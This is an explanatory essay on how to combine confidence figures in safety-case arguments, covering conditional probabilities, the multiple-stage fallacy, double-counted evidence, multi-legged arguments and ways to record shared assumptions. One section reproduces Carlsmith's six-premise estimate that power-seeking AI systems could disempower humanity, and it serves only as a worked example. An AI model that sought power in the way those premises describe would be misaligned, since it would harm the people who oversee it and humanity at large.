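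Bloomfield and Rushby defend the 21.8% as exact, but their defence leaves out the further side-claim and depends on the conditional wording of the later claims. That wording does not supply the suppositions that the chain rule requires. For example, a company whose monitoring takes a month to notice an attack could still revise its safety case within five days of noticing, and the removal claim doesn't mention revision.

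If the figures are unconditional, the right answer depends on what the claims have in common. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the safety team is well funded. Assume also that the claims are independent once the funding is known.

| Claim | If well funded | If poorly funded | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.80 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Revision | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Removal | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.56 |

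The averages match the published figures, but confidence in all three claims together is now 0.6 × 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.80, or about 36%. The chain rule gives the same result. If monitoring detects every attack within a day, the team must be well funded, so confidence in revision rises to 0.95 and confidence in removal to 0.80. Multiplying these by the 0.48 confidence in monitoring again gives about 36%.

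Success at an earlier step could also lower confidence in later ones. Monitoring that catches everything may raise so many alarms that staff fall behind and executives stop reacting. If successful detection lowered confidence in revision to 0.70, and success in both lowered confidence in removal to 0.40, the result would be about 13%.

The researchers chose the inputs themselves, so there are no assessors to ask whether the figures were meant as conditional or unconditional. Their product formula assumes that the claims are independent, which would make the conditional and unconditional figures equal, but they then say that the claims are not fully independent. The 21.8% is best treated as an illustration of the arithmetic.

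Whether the numbers are read as conditional or unconditional also affects how demanding a target is. The researchers calculate that 95% confidence in the parent claim would require about 99.3% for each of the seven values behind it, and they doubt that anyone could achieve this. With the chain rule, the 99.3% applies to conditional figures, which may be easier to reach when the claims share a cause. In the extreme case where the seven claims are either all true or all false, an unconditional confidence of 95% in each would be enough.

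### The alleged multiple-stage fallacy

Forecasters have argued about the same problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and human reasoning, calls it the "multiple-stage fallacy" to list the stages leading to an outcome, give each a probability and multiply them into a small number. His main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists Silver's six stages, which ran from an early "free-for-all" to an "endgame" at the party convention. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each, and 0.5^6 is about 1.6%.

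By March 2016, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver estimated the late stages by picturing the Trump of 2015, when he should have pictured a candidate who had already won the early contests.

Suppose a candidate has a 20% chance of being strong, in which case he passes each stage with probability 0.9, and an 80% chance of being weak, in which case he passes each with probability 0.4. Before the race, his chance of passing any particular stage is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 50%. But each stage he passes makes it more likely that he is strong.

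| Stages already passed | Probability that he is strong | Probability of passing the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The values in the last column multiply to about 11%, seven times the 1.6% that comes from using 50% for every stage. After four successes, the chance of passing both remaining stages is about 72%.

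Yudkowsky thinks that even people who know the rule update too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing it happen. He also says that people overlook other routes to the outcome, and that they prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look unlikely. Ten stages at 80% each give about 11%. He concludes that nobody should use the method.

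One forecast is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. By March 2016 the markets also reflected months of news that was not available when Silver made his forecast, and Yudkowsky accepts that a low initial estimate may have been reasonable. Replacing Silver's last two stages with a single 74%, and leaving the other four at 50%, raises the forecast only to about 4.6%.

Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work, meaning that a person frozen after death can later be revived. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that his figures were conditional all along. For example, he had given a low probability to the risk that running a simulated person would cost too much, because a society that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers. He agreed that it is hard to update far enough, but defended the method because it makes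 people think through the steps. He pointed out that businesses routinely use it to estimate how many customers will complete each step towards a purchase, and said it does much better there than a single overall guess.

However, the footnote that Kaufman quotes in his defence first defines each probability of failure as conditional on nothing earlier having gone wrong, then describes one of them as the chance that society won't collapse but his cryonics organisation goes out of business anyway, which is a joint probability. Suppose society survives with probability 0.6, and the organisation fails in half of those cases. The conditional probability of failure is 0.5, so the chance of getting past both dangers is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The joint probability that society survives and the organisation fails is also 0.30. Someone who mistakes this for the conditional probability will calculate the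 chance of getting past both dangers as 0.6 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.42, which is too optimistic.

An assessor who has heard about the fallacy can also overcorrect. In the model above, they might decide after a single success that the candidate must be strong, and use 0.9 for all five remaining stages. This gives 0.5 × 0.9^5, or about 30%, when the correct figure is 11%.

Estimating a combined probability directly, without stages, has its own bias. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, had 29 students watch marbles being drawn from five boxes and then estimate the chance of drawing a particular pair of marbles from two boxes, one from each. The estimates were on average 0.18 too high, and still 0.17 too high after the students had seen twice as many draws. About half the time, the students rated a pair as more likely than one of its two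 members, though a pair can never be more likely than either member. Most seemed to take a weighted average of the two probabilities instead of multiplying them. With 80% of the weight on the less likely event, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 average to 0.56, while multiplying them gives the correct answer of 0.40.

In a second experiment, the students overestimated less when they had memory aids showing the separate probabilities, which supports writing the stages down. But the draws were independent, so the experiments cannot show whether people update enough from one stage to the next.

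### One estimate in six steps

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, took precautions against the alleged fallacy. He estimated the probability that power-seeking AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe (the destruction of humanity's long-term potential) by 2070. He gave each premise a probability that assumes all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability |
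|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand how power works | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
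| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022.

He wrote the supposition beside each premise, and his comments suggest that he used it. For example, he explained the 65% for premise 4 by saying that the probability "goes up a lot" once premises 2 and 3 are true. He still thought he might have updated too little, or that the number of premises might have influenced the total. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also restated it in terms of things going well, which gave about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

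Carlsmith says these checks are weak because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises. He had also tried to make his numbers consistent across the versions, so they were likely to agree. He adds that using few premises carries the opposite risk, since it can hide how many separate things have to happen. Because a catastrophe could occur even if some of the six premises were false, he treats the product as a lower bound and would add perhaps one or two percentage points.

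Small failures to update would change the result a lot. Adding ten percentage points to each of premises 2 to 5 doubles it to about 10%. Carlsmith's own low and high inputs gave results from about 1% to about 40%.

### Asking for the right number

The wording of a question can make clear which number the assessor should give. At the level crossing, the assessor has already given 0.855 for G1, the claim that the detector misses few enough obstacles. An engineer now wants a figure for G2, the claim about false alarms, to multiply by 0.855.

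| Question | Answer | Answer × 0.855 |
|---|---|---|
| "How confident are you that the detector raises few enough false alarms?" | 0.855 | 0.731 |
| "How confident are you that it misses few enough obstacles and raises few enough false alarms?" | 0.812 | 0.694 |
| "Suppose you learn that it does miss few enough obstacles in service. How confident would you then be that it raises few enough false alarms?" | 0.95 | 0.812 |

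Only the question that begins with "suppose" leads to the correct product. Its answer is 0.95 because, given the assessor's beliefs, learning that G1 is true removes all doubt about assumption A.

The supposition has to be about the detector itself. An assessor who supposes only that the reviewers have accepted the argument for G1 might stay close to 0.855, because reviewers can accept an argument based on unrepresentative recordings.

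Counting projects makes the question harder to misread: "Of 1,000 projects like this one, you expect 855 to have a detector that misses few enough obstacles. In how many of those 855 does the detector also raise few enough false alarms?" The answer is about 812 of the original 1,000, so nobody needs to multiply probabilities.

The engineer can check the answer by asking about the other 145 projects. In 100 of them the test data are unrepresentative, and the assessor gives G2 no chance. In the remaining 45, she expects G2 to hold in 95%, or about 43. Adding 812 and 43 gives 855, which matches her unconditional confidence in G2. If she had said 855 in 1,000 overall but 95% in both groups, her answers would contradict each other, and the engineer would need to find out which question she had misunderstood.

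When the shared assumption is known, it is simpler to ask about it first. The engineer asks how confident the assessor is that the test data represent the conditions of use, then how confident she would be in G1 if they do, and then how confident she would be in G2 if G1 is also true. Her answers of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.95 multiply to 0.812, and the doubt about A enters the calculation only once.

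## When the same evidence is counted twice

An assessor can also count a piece of evidence twice, which causes a different error from counting an assumption twice. Counting evidence again moves confidence too far up or down, depending on which way the evidence points.

Suppose an assessor thinks a detector is equally likely to be adequate or inadequate. Adequate detectors pass a test 80% of the time, and inadequate ones pass it 20% of the time. Of 1,000 such detectors, 400 adequate and 100 inadequate ones pass, so a pass should raise her confidence that the detector is adequate to 0.80. If two documents report the same test and she mistakes them for reports of two tests, her confidence rises to 0.94. If she counted a failure twice in the same way, her confidence would fall to 0.06 instead of 0.20.

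Pieces of evidence that look separate can come from the same dataset. At the level crossing, a team might write two reports on missed obstacles from the same set of recordings, one counting video frames and the other counting objects. The team might also use one dataset to support both an assumption and the claim that depends on it.

### Fusing an opinion with a copy of itself

In Subjective Logic, an assessor combines several opinions about one claim by fusion. Jøsang (2007), in *Cumulative and Averaging Fission of Beliefs*, describes two kinds. Cumulative fusion adds the observations together, which suits two sensors that watched a process at different times. Averaging fusion takes their mean, which suits two sensors that watched it at the same time. For opinions with beliefs b₁ and b₂ and uncertainties u₁ and u₂, the formulas are:

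- cumulative: b = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁) / (u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂) and u = u₁u₂ / (u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂)
- averaging: b = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁) / (u₁ + u₂) and u = 2u₁u₂ / (u₁ + u₂).

With the usual prior weight of 2, eight successful tests and no failures give a belief of 8/10 and an uncertainty of 2/10. The table shows the result of fusing this opinion with a copy of itself.

| Opinion | Belief | Uncertainty | Equivalent number of successes |
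|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.20 | 8 |
| After cumulative fusion | 0.89 | 0.11 | 16 |
| After averaging fusion | 0.80 | 0.20 | 8 |

Cumulative fusion of ten copies of the same eight successes would raise belief to 0.98, even though nobody had run any more tests. Averaging prevents this, but it discards evidence when the sources are separate, because two different sets of eight successes justify a belief of 0.89.

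Neither cumulative nor averaging fusion suits evidence that partly overlaps. Suppose two testers each report eight successes, and four of the tests are the same. The twelve different tests give a belief of 12/14, or 0.86, but cumulative fusion gives 0.89 and averaging gives 0.80. Fission, the main subject of Jøsang's paper, reverses fusion by removing one opinion's contribution from a combined opinion. The four shared tests alone would give a belief of 0.67, and removing that opinion once from the cumulative result leaves the correct 0.86. The testers can do this only if they know which tests they shared.

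When an assessor averages more than two sources a pair at a time, the result also depends on the order. If three sources report eight, eight and two successes, the mean is six. Averaging the two eights first, and then averaging the result with the third source, gives five. Averaging an eight with the two first, and then the result with the other eight, gives 6.5. *Multi-Source Fusion Operations in Subjective Logic* (2018) notes this general problem and credits Jøsang and co-authors with a version of averaging that handles all the sources at once.

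Choosing between the operators requires a test of whether the evidence is independent. Herd and colleagues require that the evidence not overlap. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014) reports that the literature has no well-defined notion of independent evidence, and instead requires the observations to be statistically independent. Two test campaigns with no recordings in common would meet the first criterion but could fail the second if the same badly adjusted camera made both sets, because their errors would tend to be correlated.

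Doubt about a source can be counted twice even when its reports are separate. Suppose a buyer hears two reports about a seller through one friend, discounts each for her doubts about the friend, and then combines the results. Her calculation now counts her opinion of the friend twice, as *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* explains for networks of this kind. An engineer makes the same mistake by discounting two simulation results for doubt about the simulator and then combining them as if they were independent.

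Cumulative fusion requires independent evidence, and Herd and colleagues acknowledge that assurance arguments often violate this requirement, for example when several metrics rely on the same dataset or AI model. They recommend averaging when evidence is dependent. Their worked example doesn't test the problem, because one of the two goals it fuses has no evidence, and fusing an opinion with a vacuous one leaves the first unchanged.

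An assessor who cannot list the observations can still work out how much the overlap might matter. Bloomfield and Rushby treat each support as removing some concerns about a claim. If two supports each give 49% confidence, the combined confidence is 49% when they remove the same concerns, 74% when they are independent, and 98% when they remove entirely different concerns. Two reports on one dataset are probably close to the 49% case.

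Bloomfield and Rushby say that assuming independence can introduce more error when confidence in each support is low. However, the error can still be large relative to the remaining doubt when confidence is high. In their example, with 95% confidence from testing and 90% from static analysis, assuming independence gives a doubt of 0.5%, but the correct doubt could be 5%, ten times as much.

### Arguments with two legs

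Some safety standards suggest supporting a claim with two different lines of argument, which engineers call legs. One UK defence standard proposed a leg based on logical proof and another based on statistical testing. The safety case for the Sizewell B reactor's protection software also had two legs.

*On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) reports that engineers build argument legs in very different ways. In one arrangement, two teams analyse the same evidence without talking to each other. This guards against a mistake by either team, but any fault in the data affects both analyses, and treating their conclusions as independent would count the data twice.

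A second leg is useful mainly because its assumptions may hold when those of the first fail. Bloomfield and Littlewood consider a testing leg that leaves 10% doubt if its assumption holds, and they give that assumption a 10% chance of failing. They treat the claim as false if the assumption fails, so their confidence in the claim is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. They then add a second testing leg with the same figures.

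| Chance that both assumptions fail | Confidence with two legs |
|---|---|
| 10%, because they always fail together | 81% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1% | 89.1% |
| 0%, because they never fail together | 90% |

Confidence never exceeds 90% because of the cautious assumption that two valid testing legs give no more confidence than one. This would be right if both legs used the same test results. At the other extreme, if two valid legs made the claim certain and the legs' assumptions were independent, confidence would be 97.2%.

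Combining testing with proof can do better. In the example, a successful proof that a program matches its specification leaves no doubt if the specification is right. If there is a 10% chance that the specification is wrong, the proof alone gives 90% confidence. Adding the testing leg raises this to 98.1% if the assumptions behind the two legs are independent, but adds nothing if they always fail together.

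Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that the assumptions would be independent in practice. Engineers who learned that their tests did not represent real use might reasonably suspect that they had also misunderstood the requirements and so written the wrong specification. Bloomfield and Littlewood also cite a study of physical constants such as the speed of light, which found that physicists had been overconfident about the accuracy of their estimates for more than a century, despite checking each other's work around the world.

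Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, built a Bayesian network to calculate how much each leg adds. The claim is that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. The network has six variables:

- the system's true probability of failure on demand
- whether the specification is correct
- whether the test oracle is correct
- whether the tests find any failures
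- whether the system passes verification against its specification
- whether the assessor accepts the claim.

Littlewood and Wright use twelve numbers to describe what an expert believes before seeing the evidence. Some give the probability of each combination of a right or wrong specification and a right or wrong oracle. They then suppose that the tests find no failures and the system passes verification. They cautiously assume that a wrong oracle never reports a failure and that any system passes verification against a wrong specification.

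The results depend heavily on whether the two assumptions fail together. In one calculation, the system passes 4,602 tests, the specification has a 20% chance of being wrong, and verification against a correct specification makes no mistakes. If the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, the final doubt about the claim is about 0.0002. If the oracle is always wrong in those cases, the doubt is 0.098, more than 400 times as high.

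Two of their other examples show what a second leg can add. The examples differ in several settings, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Expert's beliefs | Doubt with verification only | Doubt with testing only | Doubt with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% confident in the specification and in the oracle, with errors that tend to coincide | 0.12 | 0.074 | 0.062 |
| 65% confident in the specification and 50% in the oracle, with errors that tend not to coincide | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.045 |

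In the second row, adding a leg cuts the doubt by almost two-thirds, a result the paper's abstract highlights. Multiplying the separate doubts as if the legs were independent would give about 0.014, less than a third of the correct figure.

Even this improvement depends on unusual beliefs. Under the probabilities in the second row, the oracle is right in 71% of cases where the specification is wrong, but in only 38% of cases where the specification is right. Littlewood and Wright, however, describe the association as positive, and elsewhere they expect errors in the specification and the oracle to occur together. Making the association positive in their formula, with the other settings unchanged, gives a doubt of about 0.09 with both legs, so the second leg removes only about a quarter of the doubt.

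### Evidence about a claim and its assumption

A test result can also change how much an assessor should trust the test. Suppose half of all systems are sound and half faulty, and the oracle works in 900 of 1,000 projects, whether the system is sound or faulty. A working oracle passes every sound system and one faulty system in ten, while a broken oracle passes every system.

| | Sound systems that pass | Faulty systems that pass |
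|---|---|---|
| Oracle works | 450 | 45 |
| Oracle is broken | 50 | 50 |

Of the 595 systems that pass, 500 are sound, so confidence in the system rises from 0.50 to 0.84. But the oracle works in only 495 of the 595 projects, so confidence in the oracle falls from 0.90 to 0.83. An assessor who averages over whether the oracle works has to use the new figure, which gives 0.83 × 0.91 + 0.17 × 0.50, or about 0.84. Using the old 0.90 would give 0.87.

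The test result should affect both figures here, because each is the confidence the assessor should have after seeing it. She counts the result twice if she argues in a circle, for example that the pass shows the system is sound, that a sound system ought to pass, and that the oracle must therefore be working. If this raised her confidence in the oracle to 0.95, her confidence in the system would be 0.89, even though the pass was a reason to trust the oracle less.

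The same danger exists at the level crossing. A detector that finds every obstacle in the recordings may be very good, or the recordings may be easier than the real crossing. A good score is therefore poor evidence for assumption A, and comparing the recordings with a survey of the crossing would be a better test.

Littlewood and Wright found an extreme case in which passing a test lowers confidence in the system itself. An expert starts 99.6% confident in the claim. After the system handles 17,921 test demands without a failure, that confidence falls to 66.8%.

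The expert's starting beliefs explain the fall. They imply a failure rate of about 4 in 10,000 if the specification is right, so the expert expects about seven failures in the test. The test showed none, which a wrong oracle would explain, so the probability that the oracle is wrong rises from 0.6% to 47%. The expert also believes that if the oracle is wrong, the specification is usually wrong too, and that a system built to a wrong specification would fail about a third of the time on average.

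A second leg can also reduce confidence. In another example, testing and verification each raise confidence when used alone, but adding verification to testing lowers it.

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 0.800 |
| Verification only | 0.966 |
| Testing only | 0.9996 |
| Both | 0.967 |

This expert gives the system only about a 1% chance of being perfect, even if the specification is right. Almost no imperfect system passes verification against a right specification, but any system passes against a wrong one. A pass is therefore more than 100 times as likely if the specification is wrong. After the clean test, the pass raises the expert's probability that the specification is wrong from 0.04% to 3.7%. In nearly all the cases where the specification is wrong, the oracle is wrong too, so the clean test gives no reassurance.

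Littlewood and Wright question whether real experts hold beliefs like these, and their cautious assumptions about wrong oracles and specifications probably strengthen the effect. They found no example in which adding a clean test to successful verification lowered confidence, although in one it raised confidence only from 0.67018 to 0.67025. Still, the effect has an ordinary cause, since a result that looks too good can be a reason to suspect the check. They warn that someone who simply entered numbers into such a network might never notice the effect.

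### Whether people notice a shared source

In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) tested whether people allow for overlapping information. Participants estimated an unknown number and earned more for accurate answers. Four computers each produced an independent estimate. Participants saw computer A's estimate directly, along with reports from three intermediaries, each of which averaged A's estimate with that of a different one of the other three computers.

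In one round, the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0. Participants saw computer A's estimate of 12 directly, but intermediaries averaged each of the others with it, so the reports were 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. These reports average about 9.9, which gives A's estimate too much weight. Participants could correct this because they knew how the intermediaries worked. For example, if 10.5 is the average of 12 and another number, that number must be 9. The four original estimates average 7.75. The participants' median answer was 9.2, compared with 8 in a control group that saw the original estimates.

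Enke and Zimmermann measured the error on a scale where 0 means allowing fully for the overlap and 1 means ignoring it. Across ten rounds, the median was 0.68, compared with 0.05 in the control group. They then changed the conditions to see what would reduce the error.

| Change | Median error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.68 |
| Three times the reward for accuracy | 0.65 |
| Trading in a market, with feedback after each round | 0.69 |
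| A simpler version of the task | 0.00 |
| A hint to think carefully about what the intermediaries do | 0.09 |
| Advice to work out the average of the computers' estimates | 0.00 |

The participants could evidently do the arithmetic, but most of them didn't notice that it was needed. When the intermediaries introduced a different distortion, multiplying single estimates by 1.5 instead of mixing them, the median error was zero.

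Participants also differed widely. A two-group statistical model puts 17% of them close to the correct answer and the other 83% at about 0.79 on the scale. In the market version, traders who ignored the overlap pushed prices too high or too low, even though they could learn from other people's offers and their own profits.

In an earlier version of the paper, from 2013, Enke and Zimmermann used a more familiar task. They gave participants two newspaper articles reporting related forecasts of German economic growth, and again found that people treated the forecasts as more independent than they were.

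Later work on related tasks suggests that this kind of neglect is not universal. *How to Alleviate Correlation Neglect*, by Weber, Laudenbach and Ungeheuer, examines how people divide money between investments whose returns move together. Participants neglected the correlation when they read a description of the probabilities, but accounted for it when they sampled outcomes themselves. In the experiment in *Correlation neglect and case-based decisions* (2018), people valued a lottery after seeing results from that lottery and another one. The experiment found no sign of correlation neglect, although Bayesian reasoning could not explain the valuations when the two lotteries' payoffs were negatively correlated.

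Enke and Zimmermann's study is closer to an assessor's problem than these two, because it concerns reports that share a source rather than outcomes that move together. Their participants had an easier task than most assessors, because they knew exactly which estimate each report was based on. A reviewer with forty documents may have no way to tell that three of them analyse the same recordings.

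## Recording where an assumption has been used

A reviewer can tell that three reports analyse the same recordings if each one names them. An assurance argument needs a similar record of where each assumption is used. The mark that Herd and colleagues put on a consumed assumption is a start, but it does not protect a claim at the same level.

### What a consumed mark has to record

If one engineer averages over A at G1 and a colleague does the same at G2, neither breaks the rule against reapplying a consumed assumption higher up, but the confidence in the top goal still comes out as 0.731 instead of 0.812.

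If the mark at G1 also covers G2, the colleague leaves A out and passes 0.95 up. The result, 0.855 × 0.95 = 0.812, is correct only because both claims have zero confidence when A fails. If the engineers' estimate of 0.58 replaces zero, the same method gives 0.867, but the correct figure is 0.846 even if the claims share nothing except A. For the camera and radar, where one adequate detector is enough, the method gives 0.993 instead of 0.898, even with zero confidence when A fails.

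It is safer to leave both claims conditional and average over A once, at the goal they jointly support. In general, an assessor may average over an assumption at a claim only if every use of that assumption, and everything else that depends on it, lies beneath that claim.

A goal with several parents makes this harder to check. Suppose G1 also supports the claim, in another branch, that trains may approach the crossing faster. That claim depends on A through G1, although no arrow connects it to the oval for A. The assessor has to keep A open until the branch about speed joins the others.

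To apply the rule, people need a record that contains:

- a single name for each assumption, so that readers recognise "the test data represent the conditions of use" and "the recordings are typical of the site" as the same statement
- every claim, item of evidence and other assumption that depends on it
- the probability that the assessor gave it, because two teams may have used different figures
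- confidence in the claim with the assumption and without it, so that someone can undo the averaging.

An assessor needs to undo the averaging when an argument grows. Suppose the assessor has averaged over A at the top goal and recorded only the result, 0.812. Another team then adds a claim about cyclists, which rests on A and has the same confidence figures as G1. A new goal needs both this claim and the old top goal. Multiplying 0.812 by 0.855 gives 0.694, which is too low because it counts the doubt about A twice. If the record also gives confidence in the old top goal as 0.9025 with A and zero without it, the assessor can reopen A and calculate 0.9 × 0.9025 × 0.95, or about 0.772.

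### Multiply first, then average

Variable elimination, a standard method for Bayesian networks, solves the same problem. It works with factors, which are tables that give a number for each combination of values of their variables. For the level crossing, three factors include A: the probability of A, confidence in G1 when A holds and when it fails, and confidence in G2 in the same two cases.

Zhang and Poole, in *Exploiting Causal Independence in Bayesian Network Inference*, eliminate a variable as follows:

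1. Take every factor that mentions the variable off the list.
2. Multiply those factors together.
3. Add up the result over the variable's possible values, and put the new factor on the list.

*Exploiting Contextual Independence In Probabilistic Inference* (2011) proves that after one variable is summed out, the factors on the list still multiply to the correct probability for the remaining variables. A factor that doesn't mention the summed-out variable has the same value in every term of the sum, so it can be moved outside. The paper compares this step to the school rule xy + xz = x(y + z).

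A factor that does mention the variable has to stay inside the sum. For G1 and G2, the correct calculation is

P(G1 and G2) = P(A) × P(G1|A) × P(G2|A) + P(not A) × P(G1|not A) × P(G2|not A).

Multiplying two separate averages produces four terms instead of two. In the two extra terms, which have a total weight of 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, A is true for one claim and false for the other. This is impossible because G1 and G2 rely on the same recordings, which are either representative or not.

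An assessor can average over A earlier if she keeps a joint table for G1 and G2 instead of a separate number for each. In 1,000 projects, both claims are true in about 812, exactly one is true in about 86, and neither is true in about 102. These counts give the right answer whether a goal needs both claims (812) or at least one (812 + 86 = 898).

### Three claims and two assumptions

Suppose the railway adds a goal G3, that the detector keeps working in the weather at the crossing. G3 depends on assumption B, that a survey of the site describes the weather accurately. The assessor gives B a probability of 0.8, and her confidence in G3 is 0.95 if B holds and zero if it fails. In the new diagram, the top goal requires both G3 and a performance goal, which requires both G1 and G2.

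Only G3 depends on B, so if A and B are independent, the assessor can average over B there and get 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. Everything that depends on A is below the performance goal, so she averages over A at that goal and gets 0.812. Confidence in the top goal is 0.812 × 0.76, or about 0.617. If she had averaged over every assumption at the lowest claims, she would have got 0.855 × 0.855 × 0.76, or about 0.556.

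Now suppose the test team used the same survey to decide which conditions to record. Representative recordings are then a sign that the survey is accurate. Let the probability of B be 0.85 if A holds. Since B has an overall probability of 0.8, its probability if A fails must be 0.35.

| Projects out of 1,000 | B holds | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A holds | 765 | 135 | 900 |
| A fails | 35 | 65 | 100 |

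All three claims can be true only in the 765 projects where both assumptions hold. They are all true in 0.95³ of those, or about 656, so the correct confidence is 0.656.

The assessor can no longer average over A at the performance goal, because G3 now depends on A through B and lies outside that goal. She can still eliminate B at G3, but this gives two confidence values for G3, 0.8075 (0.85 × 0.95) if A holds and 0.3325 (0.35 × 0.95) if A fails. A is then an open assumption for every goal below the top.

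| Goal | Confidence if A holds | Confidence if A fails |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | 0.95 | 0 |
| G2 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Performance goal | 0.9025 | 0 |
| G3 | 0.8075 | 0.3325 |
| Top goal, before averaging | 0.729 | 0 |

Averaging over A at the top gives 0.9 × 0.729, or 0.656. The earlier figure of 0.76 is still correct for G3 alone, but it becomes misleading when someone multiplies it by another figure that depends on A.

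If nobody knows how strongly A and B are linked, the assessor can still calculate a range for confidence in the top goal. Both assumptions hold in at least 700 projects and at most 800, so the confidence is between 0.600 and 0.686. A railway that requires 0.55 can ignore the link, but one that requires 0.65 has to investigate it.

### Fixing the shared assumptions

The table of 1,000 projects is an example of conditioning, which Judea Pearl described in his 1988 book on Bayesian networks. The assessor chooses a set of shared assumptions. For each combination of true and false assumptions, she works through the argument with ordinary multiplication, then weights the answer by the probability of that combination. She has to store the list of assumptions and the probability of each combination.

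*Bucket elimination* (Dechter, 2013) calls the fixed variables a cutset, because removing them leaves a network without loops. Only assumptions that create loops need to be fixed. If an argument has 30 independent assumptions and three of them are shared, fixing those three takes eight calculations, while fixing all 30 would take more than a billion. The assessor can average over each of the other 27 where it is used.

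Discharging a shared assumption simplifies the calculation in the same way. Once a variable has been observed, Dechter's method inserts its value into each factor separately, so it doesn't have to multiply the factors into one large table. If the railway establishes that A holds, the assessor can treat G1 and G2 separately again, but she must also raise the probability of B from 0.80 to 0.85. Confidence in the top goal is then 0.729, compared with 0.686 if she leaves B at 0.80.

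### Labels that list the assumptions

A truth maintenance system (TMS) is a program that records the inferences made by another program. *An Assumption-Based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) introduced a version that labels each conclusion with the sets of assumptions it follows from.

To use such labels for the level crossing, the assessor needs a name for the doubt that remains when A and B hold. Let R1 be the assumption that, if the recordings are representative, the test report is right about missed obstacles. R1 has probability 0.95. R2 and R3 are the corresponding assumptions for G2 and G3.

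| Conclusion | Label |
|---|---|
| G1 | {A, R1} |
| G2 | {A, R2} |
| Performance goal | {A, R1, R2} |
| G3 | {B, R3} |
| Top goal | {A, B, R1, R2, R3} |

The program forms the label of the performance goal by merging the sets for G1 and G2. A set cannot contain the same element twice, so A appears only once, however many claims use it. The probability of the top goal's set is the probability that A and B both hold, multiplied by 0.95³. This gives 0.617 if A and B are independent and 0.656 if they are linked as above.

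A label can contain several sets of assumptions if there are several ways to reach a conclusion. *Combining Symbolic and Numeric Approaches to Uncertainty Management* (2013) describes how the program keeps labels short. The program discards a new set that contains all the assumptions of an existing one, and removes an existing set if a new one needs only some of its assumptions. If a colleague found a second argument for G1 that needed A, R1 and a further assumption, the label would not change.

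The program also keeps a list of "nogoods", which are sets of assumptions that cannot all be true, such as the assumptions that the floodlights stay on all night and that they stay off. If a set in a label contains a nogood, the program removes that set from the label. If this empties the top goal's label, no consistent set of assumptions supports that goal.

Labels make it easy to check what would happen if an assumption failed. If B fails, for example, the top goal and G3 lose their support, while G1 and G2 keep theirs. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of methods for revising beliefs, lists this ease of checking among the advantages of labels, because the program can switch between sets of assumptions without repeating the inferences.

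*A Logical Interpretation of Dempster-Shafer Theory, with Application to Visual Recognition* (2013) turns a label into a number by treating the label as a logical expression and assigning probabilities only to the assumptions. The program then adds up the probabilities of all the consistent combinations of assumptions that yield the conclusion. The result is the probability that the evidence is sufficient to prove the conclusion, as *Syntax-based Default Reasoning as Probabilistic Model-based Diagnosis* (2013) explains. A detector can be adequate even if nobody can prove it, so this figure is cautious in the same way as setting confidence to zero when an assumption fails.

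### Formulas, covariances and trust networks

Probabilistic databases keep a similar record, called lineage. Each answer to a query has a logical formula that shows which uncertain records the answer came from. The database calculates its probability from that formula, not from the probabilities of intermediate results.

For the camera and radar, the formula is "(A and R1) or (A and R2)", with R2 now standing for the remaining doubt about the radar. This simplifies to "A and (R1 or R2)". Each symbol appears once, so ordinary arithmetic gives the correct answer, 0.9 × 0.9975, or about 0.898. Some formulas cannot be written with each symbol appearing only once. If a goal needs any two of three detectors to work, at least one detector must appear in the formula more than once, and the database must use a slower method.

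A formula can be much shorter than a label. Suppose a goal needs ten claims, and each claim has two possible supports that nothing else uses. The formula contains 20 symbols, but the label lists 2^10, or 1,024, sets of assumptions.

Covariance tracking stores the covariance of each pair of claims, which is the probability that both are true minus the product of their separate probabilities. For G1 and G2 the covariance is 0.081, and adding it to the mistaken 0.731 gives 0.812, the probability that both are true.

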